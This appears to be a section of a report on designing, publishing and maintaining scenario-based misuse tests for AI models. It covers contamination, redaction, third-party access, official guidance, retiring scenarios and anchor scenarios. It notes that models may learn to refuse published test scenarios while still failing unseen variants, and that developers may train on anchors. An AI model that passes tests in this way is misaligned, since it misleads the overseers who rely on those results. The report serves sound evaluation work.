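Canada's innovation department (ISED) warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a fully public account of a misuse test would amount to an "adversarial playbook". Even the results can help an attacker. If a report shows that a model fails in 40% of scenarios about topic 3 with software tools, the attacker knows where to start.

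Publication also leads to contamination, where test material ends up in the training data of later models. On a knowledge exam, contamination makes a model look more capable than it is. On a scenario test, it usually makes the model look safer than it is, because a model that has learned to refuse 100 published requests may still answer a slightly different one. Many evaluators add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to filter out the material and evaluators can use to look for leaked copies. This fails if someone copies a scenario without the string, or if a developer uses the published scenarios to generate new training examples.

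If a test set is secret, outsiders can't check what it measures. When a team reports only a 2% success rate, readers can't tell whether, for example, 90 of its 100 personas announced a harmful aim in their first message, which would make them easy to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many prompts in a "harmful" set were harmless, and they could do so only because the set's creators had published it.

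| Method | What outsiders can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted examples | The style and rough difficulty of the scenarios | The team may choose flattering examples |
| Third-party access | A verdict on the whole test | Readers have to trust the third party |
| Private held-out set | Whether models do worse on scenarios that nobody has published | Outsiders can't check the quality of the set |

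A good redaction removes the dangerous details and keeps the structure of the task. A good example by McCaslin and colleagues hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows what the question requires, how long the missing passages are, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. To avoid choosing only flattering examples, the team can pick them at random. With a scenario test, unlike most knowledge exams, the team can also publish a complete conversation from a benign control, which shows the persona, the tester and the judge at work without any dangerous content. The team should use a control that it has already retired.

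Third-party access suits details that no redaction can make safe. Under STREAM, a developer can still get credit for a detail it leaves out if an independent body confirms in the model report that it has seen the detail. The value of that confirmation depends on how independent the body is. Under its published rules, SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results, and developers can have confidential business information removed from its reports but not unfavourable findings. Whenever SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

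SecureBio also withholds some tasks from all outside organizations, and regularly compares models' results on these and the rest. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 4% of 200 published scenarios and 15% of 200 held-out ones. If the team chose at random which scenarios to publish, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 17 points. The model has probably learned to refuse the published scenarios. If the choice wasn't random, the held-out scenarios may be harder. The team can check by testing an older model whose training ended before publication. If it shows the same gap, contamination isn't the cause.

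A company that runs a test on its own servers can usually see the prompts. SecureBio forbids companies from training on its tests and withholds the solutions to the private tasks it runs for them. Withholding solutions protects a knowledge exam better than a scenario test, where the desired response to a harmful request is obvious. The contract and where the model runs therefore matter more for scenario tests.

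SecureBio gives developers only overall results, so that they can't optimize for particular tasks. But readers need results by topic and attacker, and developers need to repair specific failures. A reasonable compromise is to publish separate results for groups with many scenarios, and to give the developer some of the failed conversations. The scenarios used in those conversations should then be removed from the scored set, because the developer will have worked on them.

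### What official guidance asks for

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers scenarios more fully than the other official documents. It is a second draft of voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards institute that houses CAISI, and no final version seems to have followed. NIST asks developers to write threat profiles that identify the attacker, the chain of tasks leading to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. It also asks them to record why they consider the set of profiles complete enough.

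For red-teaming, NIST advises developers to compare the testers' expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. Developers can make up for any shortfall by giving testers more access to the model or dividing the task into pieces. A harmless substitute task should be no harder than the real one, so that if testers fail at it, attackers with similar resources would probably fail at the real task. Failure at a harder substitute would show very little. Success at an easier substitute is also weak evidence, because the real task may still be out of reach.

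The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. Companies that sign the Code must test with methods that "match both the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and the model's expected use, according to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Five attempts per goal may be enough to represent the lone researcher, but they are too few to represent a criminal group whose software can send hundreds of requests.

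Signatories also need independent external evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access these evaluators should get, including access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. With that access, they can run the same scenarios with and without safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows signatories to use lighter tests during development, which don't have to meet all these requirements. A small automated scenario set would work for these tests.

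Guidance on benchmarks is newer but less directly relevant. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 draft, covers only automated benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and leaves out red-teaming. Its recommendation to adjust a test on one set of items and report results from another still applies. For scenarios, this means revising the tester's instructions on some seeds and leaving the rest untouched until the main test.

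As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of items for adjustment and 20% to 30% for the final result. That split works poorly for measuring rare failures. A set of 200 scenarios could leave 50 for the final result, and even if none of those failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. With 150 scenarios for the final result, that upper limit would be about 2%. The network acknowledges that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages.

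A working group set up by the security non-profit NTI (2026) may produce more specific conventions. It is preparing voluntary reporting conventions for tests of biological misuse.

### Retiring scenarios

A team can retire saturated scenarios, but a few clean runs don't prove that a scenario is saturated. A model that fails 26% of the time would pass ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the team should combine results from several models and editions before retiring anything.

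A scenario can also look too easy because it has leaked. If models handle the published version correctly but fail on new variants, the team should replace the scenario and keep testing that combination of topic and step. Retired scenarios can go into a separate set that the team runs on each new model to check that old failures haven't returned. The team should choose its rule for retiring scenarios before it sees a new model's results, or it could drop the ones the model fails.

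Retiring scenarios changes scores even when the model stays the same, because removing the easiest ones raises the overall failure rate. A company may also correct its rubrics or replace the judge between two system cards. Anthropic therefore warns that earlier models' scores in a new card may differ from those in previous cards. Readers comparing a new model with an older one should use the older model's score from the new card.

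A version number and a list of changes help readers see how a test set has changed. The International Network recommends three-part version numbers, with one part each for significant redesigns, smaller additions and corrections. Scores may not be comparable even when the first part is unchanged, since added scenarios alone can change the result. Without a list of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revised test has been weakened or sensibly adapted. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem with companies' safety commitments, some of which had weakened over time.

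If the team has saved its conversations, it doesn't always have to test an earlier model again from the beginning.

| What changed | What to do for the earlier model |
|---|---|
| Judge or success criteria | Judge the saved conversations again |
| Shorter turn limit | Cut the saved conversations at the new limit and judge them again |
| Added scenarios | Run only the added scenarios |
| Tester model, longer turn limit, or the target's system prompt or filters | Run every scenario again |

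### An improvement that comes from the test set

Anchor scenarios are those that a team keeps unchanged from one edition of a test to the next. They let the team compare results across editions even if the earlier model is no longer available. They should have the same mix of attackers, topics and steps as the whole test, and the team has to keep them private because it uses them the longest.

In an invented example, a team tests model A on edition 1 of a test set, which has 200 scenarios. A year later, 100 of these have leaked, so the team replaces them and tests model B on edition 2. The personas in the new scenarios happen to state their harmful aims more openly than the old ones did.

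| | Model A, edition 1 | Model B, edition 2 | Model A, edition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anchor scenarios | 20 failures | 21 failures | 18 failures |
| 100 other scenarios | 36 failures | 9 failures | 10 failures |
| All 200 scenarios | 28% | 15% | 14% |

The apparent improvement in the failure rate, from 28% to 15%, comes from the new scenarios. B does no better than A did on the anchors, and when the team runs A on edition 2, it fails 14% of the scenarios.

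If A were no longer available, the team would have only the first two columns. Assuming the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the anchors is about ±11 points, so a 13-point improvement is unlikely but a five-point one is still possible. With only 20 anchors, the interval would be about ±25 points, which is too wide to be useful. A paired analysis would usually narrow the interval.

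Comparing Model A's two results on the anchor scenarios helps check the procedure. A change from 20 failures to 18 could easily be due to chance, but a fall to five would suggest that the judge, the tester or the model itself had changed. Anchors can also leak. If Model B had improved greatly on the anchors but not on the new scenarios, its developer might have trained it on the anchors.

### Reviewing another team's test set

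If one of these questions goes unanswered, a reviewer shouldn't rely on any claim that depends on the answer, though the omission doesn't prove that the test is bad.

1. Who is the attacker, and do the testers' knowledge, tools, time and number of attempts match that person's?
2. How many usable scenarios are there for each combination of topic, step and attacker?
3. Did subject experts confirm that answering each harmful request would meet the success criteria?
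4. How often did the target model refuse the matching benign requests?
5. Did someone read the transcripts to check that the personas stayed within their knowledge and that the conversations looked real?
6. Which models served as tester and judge, and how often did the judge disagree with people about each target model?
7. Which version of the target model did the team test, and with which safeguards?
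8. Did the team decide before the test which results would change its conclusion?
9. Who outside the team has seen the scenarios, and do models do worse on the ones it kept private?
10. What has changed since the last edition, and do the anchor scenarios show the same trend as the total?
11. Has an independent expert read the full set, and who paid for the review?
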